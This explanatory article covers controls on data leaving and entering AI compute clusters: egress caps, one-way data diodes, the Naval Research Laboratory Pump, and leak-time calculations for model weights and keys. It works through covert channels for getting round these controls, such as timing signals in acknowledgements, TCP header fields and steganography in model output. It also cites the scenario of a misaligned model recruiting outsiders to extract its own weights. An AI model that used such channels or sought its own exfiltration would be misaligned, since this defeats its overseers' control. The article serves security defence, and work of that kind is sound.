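# Network egress and ingress controls for monitored AI compute clusters

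## The cluster boundary and its two directions

An AI cluster is a group of servers, usually in one building, whose accelerator chips work on shared jobs over a fast internal network. A training cluster produces a model by running it over large amounts of data and adjusting its weights, the numbers that make up the model. An inference cluster holds finished weights and uses them to answer requests. Neither is much use without a connection to the outside world. Network egress and ingress controls are the devices and rules that govern the data leaving the cluster (egress) and entering it (ingress) over this connection.

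The two directions deserve separate treatment because they carry very different amounts of data. Training sets flow in by the terabyte, while the answers that flow out are mostly short pieces of text. The model weights, which an owner most wants to keep inside, are also large, at roughly a terabyte or more for a frontier model. Ryan Greenblatt's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (Redwood Research, 2024) bases a defence on their size. Most data that people protect from exfiltration (unauthorized transfer out of a system), such as source code or emails, is small enough to send over any connection. Weights are much larger, so a low enough limit on uploads might keep them inside even after an attacker has taken over every inference server.

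### Where the boundary lies

Network engineers call traffic between a cluster and the outside world north-south, and traffic between machines inside the cluster east-west. The boundary runs through every point where one becomes the other. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for AI companies that expect attacks by the most capable states, starts from a rule of the US standards body NIST that a system connects to external networks only through managed interfaces. These are gateways, routers, firewalls and similar devices that the operator monitors and controls.

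Model weights tend to be stored in several places, although a diagram shows the cluster boundary as one line around one box. Limiting the rate of the main internet link does not protect the weights if a backup server holds a copy and has its own internet connection. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards for General-Purpose AI Systems* (2024) points out that rate limits work only if they cover every output connection of every location that stores the weights. Redwood Research proposes addressing this with a building that has a single entrance for staff, electricity and data cables.

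Checkpoints show how much depends on where the owner draws the cluster boundary. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a training run's state, from which the run can resume after a crash. Crashes are routine. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 54-day stretch of Meta's Llama 3 training with 466 interruptions, 419 of them unexpected. It counts 14 bytes per parameter for a full snapshot with the widely used Adam optimizer: 2 for the working copy of the weight, and 12 for a more precise copy plus two running statistics that the optimizer keeps. *BitSnap* (2025) gives a checkpoint size of 2.3 TB for GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. That is close to what the 14-byte rule predicts. For a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, the rule gives about 22 TB.

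Training systems normally write these snapshots to remote storage, because a power failure in a rack erases its machines' memory. If the storage is outside the boundary, the largest legitimate flow out of the cluster is a file that contains the weights, and any volume limit that lets the snapshot through would also let a thief take the weights. The storage therefore has to be inside the boundary. Encrypting the snapshots before they leave would help, but security would then depend on protecting a key only a few dozen bytes long.

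### What crosses it, and how much

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model from 2026, illustrates how much data training requires and how much it produces. DeepSeek (2026) trained it on 33 trillion tokens. A token is a word fragment of about four characters, so the training set would be roughly 130 TB as plain text. The finished model has 1.6 trillion parameters, most of them in its routed experts, as is usual for this type of model, and DeepSeek stores those at four bits each. The weights therefore take up 0.8 TB or somewhat more, and the training data is over a hundred times that size. Code and software packages also have to come in. A training cluster needs to send its weights out perhaps once, at the end, and the owner can do that on an encrypted drive. The other outbound data is logs and progress figures, and the operator chooses how much of these to record.

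An inference cluster receives weights once per model version and prompts continuously. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) examined over 100 trillion tokens of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to several hundred models. By late 2025, the average request had more than 6,000 input tokens and about 400 output tokens, including the model's internal reasoning. That is roughly 24 kB in and 1.6 kB out. Programming requests routinely exceeded 20,000 input tokens, and a prompt that fills DeepSeek's million-token limit would be about 4 MB of text.

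OpenRouter is one platform, with users of its own kind, but a much rougher figure points the same way. In *text compression can help secure model weights*, a post about their 2026 paper on shrinking model output, Roy Rinberg and his co-authors estimate from about twenty colleagues that such a team's model use produces 5 GB of egress a week and some twenty times as much ingress. (Whether a popular model's total output stays below the size of its weights is a separate and harder question.)

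Agents complicate the control of outbound traffic. An agent is a model that works in a loop and calls tools through the surrounding software to search the web, fetch a file or run a program. Aubakirova and colleagues found that such calls increased through 2025. The requests are small, but they may go to many different addresses, and they trigger actions there.

Ingress also carries risks. Thiergart and colleagues count a model's inputs among the assets that need protection, since an attacker can use them to poison the model or plant a backdoor in it. On an ordinary network, ingress also requires some egress, because the receiving computer keeps acknowledging what arrives. Even a pure download therefore needs a low-bandwidth return path, unless the owner installs a data diode, a link whose hardware can carry data in only one direction.

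### Against whom

The obvious adversary is an outside thief. Thiergart and colleagues plan for operations comparable to the work of 1,000 people over years, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art and a budget of up to $1 billion. An owner facing such an operation should expect to lose some servers, and wants a control that still works afterwards.

An insider begins with valid credentials and some knowledge of the defences. He may be able to change the control's settings or carry data out of the building on a drive, which network devices cannot detect. High-security designs therefore add other safeguards. Redwood Research would search and scan everyone who leaves the building, and Thiergart and colleagues require two people to authorize critical operations on protected models.

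The model itself may misbehave. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's approach, treats the AI system as an untrusted insider. A model can't physically carry data out, but it writes much of the traffic that the boundary has to let through, and it can look for help. Shah and colleagues mention a misaligned system that recruits a malicious actor to extract its weights. Thiergart and colleagues expect defences against states to address much of this threat too, though their first draft contains no measures specific to misaligned models.

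Sometimes the cluster's owner is the party under suspicion. For example, a state or company may have agreed to limit how it uses its chips, and another party wants to check that it complies. The party that runs the cluster and must show compliance is the Prover, and the party that checks is the Verifier. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) say the Verifier must confirm that the declared uses of large-scale computing are what the Prover claims and that there are no undeclared uses. They want methods that work even against states determined to conceal violations.

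This changes who may run the control. Thieves, disloyal staff and rogue models all act against the owner's wishes, so the owner can buy and configure the equipment, test it with practice attacks and trust the results. A Prover that wants to cheat has administrator rights on every machine, picks the suppliers, employs the technicians and can lay a second cable, so its firewall logs prove very little. But the Verifier can't just install its own device, because a device that reads all of a cluster's traffic would also be well suited to stealing the model. Baker and colleagues therefore propose devices that both sides have vetted. One is the network tap, a device on a cable that copies or inspects the traffic passing through it. The analysis would run on small computing clusters that both sides can physically secure. They add that much of this equipment has yet to be built or stress-tested.

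### Volume, destination, content

Whoever operates it, a control at the boundary can restrict how much leaves, where it goes, or what it consists of.

An egress cap controls the volume of outbound traffic by limiting the bytes that may leave the cluster per unit of time, whatever they contain. Enforcing it requires only counting bytes, so it works on encrypted traffic and doesn't depend on recognizing an attack. An owner can build the cap into the hardware by installing only slow outbound links. Thiergart and colleagues rely on it as the hard limit that holds when every other mechanism has failed or missed the attack. Some designs apply a similar limit to east-west traffic, capping the links around a pod (a group of chips tightly connected to each other and only weakly to the rest) to make large training runs impractical.

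Operators usually limit destinations with a list of permitted addresses. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends a stricter rule, that every message leaving an inference server match a request that came in. A thief then needs an outside accomplice who keeps sending requests, and identity checks on users make such accomplices easier to find. A list of permitted addresses can still let stolen data out if an approved website accepts uploads or forwards what it receives, and this traffic looks like normal use.

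Content checks include enforced message formats, software that searches outgoing files for forbidden material, and replay, which recomputes a model's output from the recorded input and compares it with the original output. Only these controls can pick out one bad message among many good ones with the same size and destination. They are also the most demanding, because the checker has to read the traffic and know what it should look like. Steganography targets that second requirement by hiding a message inside permitted content, such as ordinary-looking model output.

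### Lampson's confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes the problem of constraining a program so that it can transmit information only to its caller. It considers a customer who runs somebody else's program, the "service", on confidential data. Protection systems of the time could stop the service from opening files that the customer had not granted it, but not from passing on data it had legitimately received. Such leaks are harder for the customer to detect than wrong results because they generally leave no evidence.

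Lampson's list of possible leaks begins with crude ones, such as a service writing the data to a file that its author can read later. The service can also encode data in the bill it sends, or signal through file locks. On a system that forbids reading and writing a file at the same time, the service opens a file to signal a one and closes it to signal a zero, and an accomplice program tries to open the same file and sees whether it gets an error. Three such files, one for the data and two to keep sender and receiver in step, can carry a stream of bits although neither program ever sends the other a message. The service can also vary how heavily it loads the machine while the accomplice measures the slowdown. This channel is noisy and may be very slow, but with suitable coding it carries some information as long as the effect is not exactly zero.

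He sorted these into storage channels, legitimate channels such as the bill, and covert channels, which nobody intended to carry information, such as the load on the machine. Later writers also used "covert channel" for the misuse of storage. In an AI cluster, a shared disk is a storage channel, the model's answers are a legitimate channel that can be abused through steganography, and the timing of the packets that carry those answers is a covert channel.

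Total isolation would solve the problem completely by forbidding the program to call any other program, but Lampson thought it quite impractical. His workable version lets the caller dictate what goes into the legitimate and covert channels. The operating system enforces this, if necessary by slowing the program down or generating spurious disk activity. He warned that the overhead might be high, and doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. For customers willing to accept some leakage, he suggested the less demanding approach of bounding the capacity of the covert channels. An egress cap also limits leakage without eliminating it, but applies the limit to all outbound network traffic.

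### How long a leak takes

If only 10 GB leaves a datacenter, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB, whatever the method of attack. So Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, put the principle behind egress caps. Spread over time it becomes a formula:

time to leak = size / (cap × share of the cap the attacker can use)

File sizes are usually given in bytes and network speeds in bits per second, so converting a file size to bits means multiplying by eight. One terabyte is 8 × 10¹² bits. An attacker using the whole of a 100 Mbit/s cap would need 80,000 seconds to send it out. The table repeats this calculation for other objects, including a LoRA adapter, a small add-on file that specializes a model. Rinberg et al. put the size of such adapters at 10 to 200 MB.

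| Object | Size | At 100 Mbit/s | At 1 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training checkpoint, 1.6 trillion parameters | 22.4 TB | 21 days | 5.7 years |
| Weights | 1 TB | 22 hours | 93 days |
| LoRA adapter | 200 MB | 16 seconds | 27 minutes |
| Secret such as a key file | 10 kB | under 0.001 seconds | 0.08 seconds |

The relevant size is that of the file after the thief has compressed it, and *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) argues that compression makes theft more feasible. Compressing a terabyte to 250 GB would cut the transfer time from 93 days to 23. A thief may also accept a copy slightly worse than the original, which the owner's paying customers would not welcome.

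People disagree about what share of the cap an attacker could use. Redwood Research expects it to be small, since an attacker would have to fake a lot of traffic or hide data in real answers, which users would read and complain about. At a share of 1 percent, a 100 Mbit/s cap protects a terabyte for 93 days, as long as a fully exploited cap of 1 Mbit/s would. One reader of Rinberg's post objected similarly to calculations at full share, arguing that someone would surely notice if every customer request failed for 24 hours. That is probably true, but noticing helps only if the defenders can act before all the data has left, and the post describes the cap as a way to give them that time. An owner who wants a guarantee should calculate at full share, because any lower figure relies on assumptions about its monitoring.

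The formula can also be solved for the cap. If an owner wants 30 days to discover and stop the theft of a terabyte at full share, the cap can be at most about 3 Mbit/s. Legitimate output must also fit under the cap, so Thiergart and colleagues make their own cap conditional on the protected model being substantially larger than the outputs that need to cross the boundary. Where it isn't, they call for other controls.

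A byte counter also misses data encoded in packet timing. Suppose the cluster sends 1,000 packets a second and an attacker can place each one in any of 1,000 distinguishable time slots. Each packet then carries about 10 extra bits, for a total of 10 kbit/s. Leaking a terabyte at that rate would take 25 years, so the channel hardly matters for weights, and Redwood Research likewise thinks such side channels can stay negligible. A 10 kB secret, however, would leak in eight seconds.

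No egress cap that leaves a cluster usable will delay something as small as a password, an encryption key, a page describing a cheaper way to train, or a harmful command that an agent sends to someone else's server. A cap also does little against a Prover that secretly runs a forbidden model, because the Prover needs to send out only the model's answers. Controlling any of these therefore depends on limiting destinations and checking content, which have the weaknesses that Lampson described.

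## One-way hardware for bringing data in

Long before large AI models existed, governments needed to bring maps, software updates and copies of less secret databases into secret networks without leaking information out. Most classified systems follow a rule called Bell-LaPadula, which lets information move from a less secret ("low") system to a more secret ("high") one but not back. An ordinary network cable can carry data both ways, so on such a link only software enforces the rule.

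A data diode is hardware that carries data in only one direction. Fibre-optic links normally use two strands of glass, one for each direction, but NCC Group's *Harden your industrial control systems (ICS)* (2023) describes the Fox DataDiode as using only one. The sending computer has a light source at its end of the strand, and the receiving computer has a light sensor. Deep Secure's *Data Diode* stresses that the one-way flow doesn't rely on firmware or software. Even an attacker with administrator rights on every machine inside the cluster can't send anything back along that fibre, because the cluster's end has no transmitter.

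A data diode can be installed to let data only out or only in. The UK National Cyber Security Centre's *Secure Connectivity Principles for Operational Technology (OT)* advises industrial plants to allow only outbound flows where possible, so that they can send out readings without letting commands in. A cluster that guards model weights needs to allow only inbound flows, an arrangement that Sandia National Laboratories' *One-way network link keeps systems secure* compares to a one-way mirror, through which people inside can see out but outsiders can't see in. An inward diode doesn't make the incoming data safe, so the owner has to screen it separately. It does make an intrusion less useful, because an attacker who got in through the diode can't easily use the same path to take data out, as the Australian Signals Directorate's *Gateways* (2026) explains.

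Governments grade diodes by how thoroughly a laboratory has examined them. The usual scale comes from the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products, and runs from EAL1 to EAL7. GCSB's *Diodes* (2025), a chapter of New Zealand's government security manual, accepts an EAL2 diode, or one that meets a published protection profile, for a network classified RESTRICTED. From CONFIDENTIAL upwards it requires a "high assurance" diode, even if the network at the other end has the same classification. Australia requires evaluated diodes on all one-way gateways between networks, and the diodes must have passed a high assurance evaluation if a network is SECRET or TOP SECRET. It also calls for gateways to be tested after every configuration change and at least every six months. BAE Systems' *Cross Domain Solutions* advertises a diode certified to EAL7+.

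An owner can get good evidence that a particular diode is one-way by checking its certificate and opening the box, but neither check shows whether the building has another cable that bypasses the diode.

### Sending without replies

Ordinary network software needs replies, which a diode blocks. TCP, the protocol behind most downloads, starts each connection with an opening message and sends no data until the other side has replied. Over a diode, the opening message arrives but the reply can't come back, so the connection never opens. In a normal transfer, TCP also uses acknowledgements to determine which packets it must resend and how fast the receiver can take them.

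Diode makers work around this by putting a proxy, an intermediary computer, on each side. Owl Cyber Defense's *How Data Diodes Secure Critical Government Networks* describes a design in which the source communicates normally in both directions with the sending proxy, which acknowledges everything it receives and converts the data to a one-way protocol. A second proxy receives the stream and passes it on inside. The acknowledgements confirm only that the first proxy has the file, so nobody outside knows whether it reached the cluster.

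The sender adds redundancy in advance so that the data is likely to arrive. The simplest method is to send everything twice. Forward error correction requires less extra data because it adds repair packets computed from the original ones. For example, the sender can add an eleventh packet to a group of ten, setting each of its bits so that the total number of ones in that position, across all eleven, is even. If any one of the eleven is lost, the receiver can reconstruct it from the other ten. Stronger codes produce many repair packets for a large block, and the receiver can rebuild the block from almost any sufficiently large subset of the packets sent.

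A 100 TB training set fills about 68 billion packets carrying 1,460 bytes each. If one in a million is lost, the cluster is missing 68,000 packets, or about 100 MB. Sending everything twice would cut the expected number of missing packets to 0.07 if losses are independent, but would double the transfer time. Adding 5% more packets for repair would work about as well and add only 5% to the transfer time, as long as the sender spreads out each block's packets enough that a burst of losses doesn't remove too many from any one block.

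Bursts are the main worry because the most likely cause of data loss on a short fibre is a receiver that can't store data as fast as it arrives. The receiver can't signal the sender to slow down, so the owner has to find a speed the receiver can sustain and keep the sender below it. In a student project, *Data Diode for Air-gapped Networks*, careful memory management was enough to reach nearly 1 Gbit/s without redundancy or error correction.

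NCC Group lists its diode in 1 and 10 Gbit/s versions, and OT Security Notes' *Data Diodes* (2026), a set of teaching notes, gives a general range of 10 Mbit/s to 10 Gbit/s. Higher speeds are physically possible because the same optics carry faster links elsewhere. An owner can also run several diodes in parallel without leaking more than a single diode would.

### What an acknowledgement can carry

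Redundancy makes a missing packet unlikely, but the sender still can't confirm that everything arrived. Many operators want that confirmation, and some products sold as diodes provide it. Airbus (2025) markets a "software data diode" that returns HTTP status codes, which web servers use to report success or failure. If malicious software inside could choose among three codes for each transfer, it could leak about 1.6 bits per reply. At 1,000 transfers a second, it would take 160 years to leak a terabyte but only 50 seconds to leak a 10 kB key file.

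With plain TCP the return flow is much larger. A receiver usually sends one acknowledgement for every two full packets. The acknowledgement is 40 bytes of headers, and the two packets bring in 2 × 1,460 = 2,920 bytes of data:

40 / 2,920 ≈ 1.4 percent

An inflow of 10 Gbit/s therefore needs a return path of up to about 137 Mbit/s. If every byte on that path could carry stolen data, 1 TB could leave in about 16 hours. In the 22 hours it takes to bring in a 100 TB training set, 1.37 TB could leave, more than the weights of many frontier models.

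This is an upper bound, and it assumes that the gateway limits the return path to the volume that acknowledgements need. Without that limit, a compromised receiver could send the weights back at full speed. Most of the 40 bytes are addresses, port numbers and counters that must be correct for the connection to work, but a thief might use the 16-bit field in which the receiver states how much more data it can accept. At about 428,000 acknowledgements a second, that field alone could carry 6.8 Mbit/s, enough to send a terabyte in about two weeks. A gateway that rewrites the headers closes this route. The thief could still encode one bit in each acknowledgement by sending it promptly or slightly late, which would carry about 428 kbit/s.

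The timing of an acknowledgement is a covert channel in Lampson's sense, and it is hard to remove because a useful acknowledgement has to depend on something that happened inside the receiving network. *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication* (Kang and Moskowitz, 1993) states that, in classified networks, communication from a lower to a higher classification level is unreliable without acknowledgements but can be insecure with them.

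### The Pump

Kang and Moskowitz worked at the US Naval Research Laboratory, where the problem came up in copying a low database to a high one. Their answer was a trusted device between the two systems that acknowledges messages itself. It works as follows:

1. The low system sends a message to the Pump and keeps a copy.
2. The Pump puts the message in a buffer with room for *n* messages. After a random delay it sends the low system an acknowledgement, and the low system deletes its copy and sends the next message.
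3. Meanwhile, the Pump delivers the oldest message in the buffer to the high system, and deletes it once the high system acknowledges it. If no acknowledgement comes, the Pump tries again.

The high system's own acknowledgements end at the Pump, so they can't carry any content out. If the buffer is on storage that survives a crash and each message has a number, a crash won't lose messages or deliver them twice.

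The high system can still leak information through timing when the buffer is full. The Pump cannot accept a new message until the high system removes one, so the high system controls when the low system gets its acknowledgement. Kang and Moskowitz consider an attacker with a Trojan horse (a malicious program hidden inside a legitimate one) on each side. The high-side Trojan horse stops accepting messages until the buffer fills, then frees one space after 1 millisecond to signal a zero or after 2 milliseconds to signal a one.

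If the Pump adds no random delay, a channel that uses delays of 1 ms and 2 ms can carry about 690 bit/s. Any signal lasting *k* milliseconds ends with one of these two delays, so the number of different signals of length *k* is the number of length *k* − 1 plus the number of length *k* − 2, as in the Fibonacci sequence. The count grows by a factor of about 1.618 per millisecond, which gives log₂ 1.618, or about 0.69, bits per millisecond. Allowing longer delays as additional symbols raises the limit to one bit per millisecond. In general, the bound is 1/*O*, where *O* is the shortest time in which the low system can get an acknowledgement.

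The random delays are there to blur these signals and to keep the buffer from filling in the first place. The Pump tracks the high system's average response time over its last *m* messages, and slows the low system to about the same pace. If the low system were faster, the buffer would fill and open the channel. If it were slower, both computers would waste time waiting. The average delay that the Pump adds is

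average added delay = *H* − *O* − *p* × *s*

where *H* is the high system's recent average response time, *p* is the probability that the buffer is full and *s* is the average wait when it is. The Pump draws each individual delay from an exponential distribution, under which short delays are common and long ones are rare but always possible. A distribution with a maximum would be unsafe, since the high system could wait until just after the maximum and send a signal that no random delay could have produced.

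An attacker can still try to signal clearly, but each symbol takes longer to send. The high system must first respond quickly *m* times to lower the average, then stall for the same length of time to fill the buffer, before it can send a symbol. With *m* at least as large as *n*, Kang and Moskowitz put the worst case at 1/(*n* × *O*), *n* times smaller than before. At 1 ms per acknowledgement, a buffer of 100 messages reduces the limit from 1,000 bit/s to 10 bit/s, and a buffer of 1,000 reduces it to 1 bit/s.

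Sending acknowledgements less often achieves the same reduction but slows every transfer. The Pump's delays barely affect an honest high system, because the low system would have had to wait for it anyway. A high system that stalls to signal raises its own average response time and slows the whole link. The designers also suggest doubling the delay once the buffer is 80 percent full and tripling it at 90 percent, which shrinks the leak but lowers throughput somewhat.

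The bound is less certain if an attacker ignores the buffer and signals by moving the average itself up and down. Kang and Moskowitz did not fully analyse this case and say only that they feel the bound still holds. Buffer size is also harder to choose than the formula suggests. In later simulations with bursty senders and busy receivers, Moskowitz and Kang found that a standard queueing model underestimates the space needed.

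The first Pump served one sender and one receiver. *A network pump* (Kang, Moskowitz and Lee, 1996) extended the design to many senders and receivers, so it must also share capacity fairly and stop one user from blocking the rest. *The Pump* (Kang, Moskowitz and Chincheck) describes how the laboratory went on to build it.

### How slow a leak is slow enough

The US Defense Department's evaluation criteria of the 1980s include a section, *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, that classes a channel above 100 bit/s as "high". Many computer terminals ran at about that speed, and it seemed wrong to call a system secure if it leaked data as fast as a common device could print. A channel below 1 bit/s was acceptable in most settings, but the system should be able to audit the use of any channel above 0.1 bit/s wherever possible.

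The limits of 0.1 and 1 bit/s were rules of thumb. A later guide to covert-channel analysis in *The Rainbow Books*, a series of US government security manuals, states that no specific policy justifies them and recommends working out what an attacker would want to steal. Its example is a system that holds 10,000 satellite images of crops and has a covert channel of 10,000 bit/s. One image takes about 200 seconds to leak, so a spy gets 18 in an hour, less than 0.2 percent of the collection. The guide describes this threat as negligible. It contrasts this with a system that generates 64-bit encryption keys, each valid for about eight hours. At 0.1 bit/s, such a key leaks in under 11 minutes.

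The point about the satellite images applies even more strongly to weights. The table compares the old thresholds with the acknowledgement channels above, all for an inflow of 10 Gbit/s.

| What the return path lets out | Rate | 1 TB of weights | 10 kB secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every byte of each TCP acknowledgement | 137 Mbit/s | 16 hours | under 0.001 seconds |
| One 16-bit field per acknowledgement | 6.8 Mbit/s | 14 days | 0.01 seconds |
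| One bit of timing per acknowledgement | 428 kbit/s | 7 months | 0.2 seconds |
| The "high" threshold | 100 bit/s | 2,500 years | 13 minutes |
| The "acceptable" threshold | 1 bit/s | 250,000 years | 22 hours |
| Nothing (strict diode) | 0 | never | never |

The 1980s thresholds are far stricter than necessary for protecting weights alone, but they still matter for small secrets such as keys. For those, a strict diode has an advantage over even a very good Pump. Newer rules don't specify a threshold. For example, a control listed by the Aerospace Corporation requires only a covert-channel analysis and an estimate of each channel's maximum bandwidth.

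### Loading a training set

At 10 Gbit/s, 100 TB crosses a diode in about 22 hours. At 1 Gbit/s, it takes a little over nine days. Training runs usually last weeks or months, so either delay would be tolerable, and the shorter one would barely affect the schedule. The sender can include a list of files with a checksum for each, a short number computed from the file's contents, so that the receiver can identify missing data. Staff inside can then request the affected files by telephone. The call is also an outbound channel, but a person controls it and it carries only a few words.

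The effect of missing data depends on the file. Losing 100 MB of text out of 100 TB would make no noticeable difference to the model, but losing one packet of a software package can stop it from installing. Code should therefore be sent with more redundancy than text, which adds almost nothing to the total data sent because code is small.

If the owner wants automatic acknowledgements, sending fewer of them, each covering more data, limits what they can leak. If the training set is divided into 1 GB files and the receiver acknowledges each file only when it is complete, the whole load produces 100,000 acknowledgements, or 1.25 per second. Even if a thief could extract about 10 bits from each one by timing it to the millisecond, the total would be 125 kB. That could include keys but is far too little for model weights. Re-timing the acknowledgements at the gateway would reduce the leak further.

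The owner could also carry the data in by hand. Suppose the training set fits on five 20 TB hard disks, each of which reads or writes 250 MB a second. Filling the disks in parallel takes 22 hours and reading them inside takes another 22, plus travel time. This is about half the speed of one fast diode, though more and faster drives would match it. Physical transport makes most sense when the data is far away behind a slow connection, or when the owner needs to bring in a large load only once.

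Security is a bigger problem with drives than speed, because a drive that brings 20 TB of text into the cluster can take 1 TB of weights out in a single trip. NCC Group adds that handling data this way introduces human error, although it sells diodes and so has a reason to say this. An owner can forbid incoming drives from leaving and destroy them inside, which uses up five disks per load. It may be simpler to combine the two methods by having staff plug the drives into a machine outside the boundary and send the contents through a diode, so that no drive enters the cluster.

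A strict diode suits work whose inputs are all known in advance and whose results aren't needed immediately. Training on a fixed data set is the clearest case. Fine-tuning on new data also fits, and so do evaluations whose results staff read on site. Operators have to work on site too, because the cluster can't send progress charts or error messages to an engineer at home. The finished weights can still leave on an encrypted drive.

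The diode rules out any work that needs two-way communication. A chatbot has to return its answers, an agent that searches the web has to send queries, and a training run spread over several sites has to exchange updates between them. Adding a second diode facing outwards makes this work possible, but the two diodes together form a two-way connection, and the outbound one will carry whatever the software behind it sends. For SECRET and TOP SECRET networks, the Australian Signals Directorate requires separate inward and outward paths, each with its own independent security functions. An inference cluster built this way could receive new weights and software through a diode at full speed without adding to its egress, but its answers to users would still have to leave by the outward path.

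## Caps on how much an inference cluster can send out

An inference cluster has to send answers to its users, so its owner can limit outgoing data but can't block it entirely. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research proposed in 2024 that AI companies set the upload limit of their inference servers close to the volume of their legitimate answers. In the best case, all the text a model sends to users over its service life would take up less data than its weights. Even a thief who controlled every server couldn't upload a full copy of the weights during that time, and would have to break into the building instead.

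Greenblatt says he isn't a security expert. He gave about 25 percent odds that such a limit could guarantee this fairly cheaply, and about 60 percent that compressing answers and restricting uploads would be a useful defence even without a guarantee. He was most unsure how many tokens a model generates per parameter.

### What a model writes in its lifetime

He expects this ratio to stay moderate for economic reasons. Chinchilla scaling, a common rule for splitting a training budget, recommends about 20 training tokens per parameter. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is close to that, with 33 trillion tokens for 1.6 trillion parameters. A company that expected users to generate far more tokens than the model was trained on would do better to spend more on training and offer a better model. He therefore thinks lifetime usage of a company's best model will exceed its training data by at most one or two orders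 of magnitude.

Cheaper models don't fit this pattern. Companies train them on far more data than the rule recommends, because a small, heavily trained model costs less to run. They then use these models to generate enormous amounts of text. Greenblatt's example was gpt-3.5-turbo. A cap protects such a model less well because the file is small and the legitimate output is large.

He also worked through the numbers for a hypothetical GPT-6. He assumed that GPT-4 takes up 1 TB after compression and that each generation has ten times as many parameters, which gives 100 TB. For the output, he imagined the model writing a short book of 100,000 tokens for every person on earth, about 8 × 10¹⁴ tokens in total. Output and weights are the same size when

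(100 × 10¹² bytes × 8) / (8 × 10¹⁴ tokens) = 1 bit per token

Plain text takes about 32 bits per token, so uncompressed output would be 32 times the size of the weights. Compressed to 0.1 bits per token, which Greenblatt calls optimistic, the output would be a tenth the size of the weights.

In a later comment on the Redwood Research proposal, he called the strategy somewhat less compelling because developers had moved towards smaller models that do more computing per answer. This shift affects uploads less than it might seem to, because reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 write long internal notes before they answer, and these can stay in the datacenter since users don't usually need to see them.

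### Anthropic's egress controls

Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had put such limits into operation. They were among more than 100 security controls in AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the stricter set of safeguards under which it was releasing its model Claude Opus 4. Anthropic singled out these "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" as more specific to model weights than the rest. They restrict how fast data can leave the environments that hold the weights, and security systems can block the traffic if unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft. Anthropic expected to lower the limits until even a thief who had compromised much of its network would find it very difficult to get the weights out undetected. Setting limits had also forced its staff to find out what data was flowing out, which helped them detect and respond to attacks in general.

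Anthropic's full report, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), describes security measures aimed at non-state attackers, while the SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues covers defenses against the most capable states.

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists egress controls first among ten notable measures. Anthropic claims only that they make stealing "multi-terabyte model weights" slower and easier to detect, and the entry gives no figure for the limit. Another measure on the list prevents anyone from writing weights to cloud storage outside the security perimeter. Customers can also reach the models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft's clouds, so the limits have to cover those sites too.

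Anthropic published a second risk report in August 2026. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report's security content, egress limits are still among the ten controls, but the report's public version redacts caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six. Sophisticated insiders and state attackers with novel exploits remain out of scope, and Anthropic says no frontier developer, itself included, can currently stop them. It expects the problem to get harder because new computing capacity comes from providers with uneven security, and because weight theft becomes more attractive as companies close off other ways of extracting a model's abilities.

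An outsider can't tell from these documents whether Anthropic's limit would delay a thief by an hour or a month. The protection a cap could provide in principle depends on the volume of legitimate output and the size of the model weights, both of which can be estimated.

### A terabyte a day

Rinberg and his co-authors estimate that OpenAI outputs about 1 TB of text a day and that a frontier model is about 1 TB in size. A cap high enough to let all this text through, about 93 Mbit/s on average, would therefore let a thief with full control of the link steal the model in about a day.

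The output figure is rough. It starts from the 7 trillion tokens a week that OpenRouter handled in November 2025 and a guess that OpenAI produces about four times as many. The calculation understates the number of bytes by a factor of four because of an error. It also assumes that half of the tokens are output, while Aubakirova and colleagues found about 400 output tokens for every 6,000 input tokens, which makes output about 6 percent of the total. Correcting both gives 0.5 TB a day. OpenAI said in October 2025 that developers were processing about 8.6 trillion tokens a day through its API. If 6 percent of those were output, that is 1.1 TB a day, not counting ChatGPT. So a terabyte a day was probably about right for late 2025.

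All these figures are based on two bytes per token, which is enough to send the token's number in the model's vocabulary. Sending the token as text takes about four bytes.

Output has probably grown a lot since. Google's total token count rose from about 500 trillion a month in May 2025 to about a quadrillion in July. If a tenth of July's tokens were output and ten datacenters shared them equally, each would have sent about 0.7 TB a day. If the total kept doubling every two months, that would reach 11 TB by March 2026. The 11 TB figure is closer to an upper limit than a forecast, because usage rarely keeps growing that fast and nobody outside Google can check the number of sites or the output share.

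Weights have grown too, but by less. Anthropic says only "multi-terabyte". Elon Musk has given 3 trillion parameters for xAI's Grok 4 and 6 trillion for Grok 5, which would be between 1.5 and 6 TB at four or eight bits per parameter. Greenblatt's 100 TB is far larger than that. If a large provider's output has risen to 16 TB a day and its weights to between 3 and 6 TB, a cap alone now delays exfiltration by between four and nine hours.

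### Datacenters, outages and spare capacity

A large company sends its text out from several datacenters. If ten datacenters share the terabyte equally, each can have a cap of 100 GB a day, and a thief inside one of them needs ten days to send out the weights. This gain disappears if the thief gets into all ten, because every site holds the full weights and each can send a different tenth. Using different cloud providers for the sites, with separate staff and credentials, makes a single break-in less likely to open them all.

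Taking over the whole channel would also cause an outage for every customer. This would alert staff, but it helps the owner only if they cut the connection before the transfer finishes. If that takes them six hours, they would stop a 24-hour transfer but not a four-hour one. A careful thief would avoid the outage by using too little bandwidth for anyone to notice.

How much that is depends on the capacity the owner keeps spare for busy hours. Suppose demand at the peak is twice the average. The cap has to allow for the peak, so over a day it would let through 2 TB although legitimate answers fill only one. The thief can use the other terabyte without delaying a single answer:

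quiet leak time = size / (cap − legitimate output)

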